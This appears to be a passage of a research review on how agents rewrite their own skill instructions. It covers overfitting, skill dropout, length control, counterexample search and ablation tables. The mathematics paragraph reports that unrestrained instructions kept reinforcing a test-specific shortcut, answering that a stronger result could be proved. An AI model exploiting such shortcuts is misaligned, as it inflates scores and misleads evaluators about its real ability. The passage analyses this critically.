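Lengthening the instructions helped at first. By round 4 they were almost fourteen times longer, and accuracy on new layouts had nearly quadrupled. After that, accuracy on familiar layouts rose while accuracy on new ones fell, as one would expect from overfitting. Between rounds 4 and 8, 13 of the 40 tasks with new layouts got worse and 5 got better. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten. The study followed only one sequence of revisions, so the decline is suggestive at best.

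Early stopping would not have found the best version. Round 1 scored best on the validation tasks, but its instructions were less accurate on new layouts than even those of round 8. Choosing the best round would have required examples of the new layouts.

Nie and colleagues combine three techniques. The first, skill dropout, hides random parts of the instructions while the agent writes an update, so that the update depends less on exact wording. The second merges, rewrites or deletes new text when an update makes the skill too complex. The third searches for a variation of an old task that the previous version of the skill could handle but the new one cannot.

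Their ablation on spreadsheet tasks tests length control and dropout separately and together. With neither, the method produced a text of 31,700 characters and reached 47.0% accuracy. Length control alone gave 13,100 characters and 55.5%, dropout alone gave 19,500 characters and 57.5%, and both together gave 11,700 characters and 59.3%. Controlling length improved accuracy, but dropout alone improved it more with a much longer text, so length does not determine accuracy. The ablation used the benchmark's ordinary test tasks, not the deliberately changed layouts, so it does not show which measure helps when layouts change.

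A separate experiment did include several kinds of change. It compared a skill library frozen after one round of learning with two versions that went through a second round, one with the three measures and one without. The table gives the percentage success rates on new tasks.

| | Frozen | Second round, unrestrained | Second round, restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 30,828 | 36,921 | 34,847 |
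| Changed context | 36.7 | 40.0 | 31.7 |
| Adversarial variation | 40.0 | 35.0 | 41.7 |
| Combination of skills | 18.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| Average | 31.7 | 29.4 | 33.3 |

The restrained version did best on average but worst when the context changed. The percentages are consistent with 60 trials of each kind. If so, the restrained version had 7 more successes out of 180 than the unrestrained version and 3 more than the frozen library. The frozen library was the shortest but did not have the highest average, so these results do not support making skills as short as possible.

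Restraint also had a drawback in mathematics. After eight rounds, the restrained instructions scored 30.2% on one set of questions and the unrestrained ones 36.4%. The unrestrained instructions had repeatedly reinforced a preference for answering that a stronger result could be proved. That answer was correct for 92 of the 217 test questions, and those 92 accounted for 85.7% of the restrained version's decline in accuracy in the later rounds. The restrained instructions had lost a shortcut that worked on this test but might well fail on another, and losing it lowered their ordinary test accuracy.

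The search for counterexamples found 12 updates that broke something the agent could do before. Some of them added little text, so a limit on update size would miss them.

Nie and colleagues call the parallel with weight penalties functional rather than literal, and they do not use PAC-Bayes. A description-length bound could in principle apply to a written skill, since a language model fixed in advance assigns a probability to any text. But the restrained spreadsheet skill has 2,341 tokens. Even at one nat per token, the KL divergence would be about 29 nats for each of the first experiment's 80 training tasks, so the bound would be vacuous.
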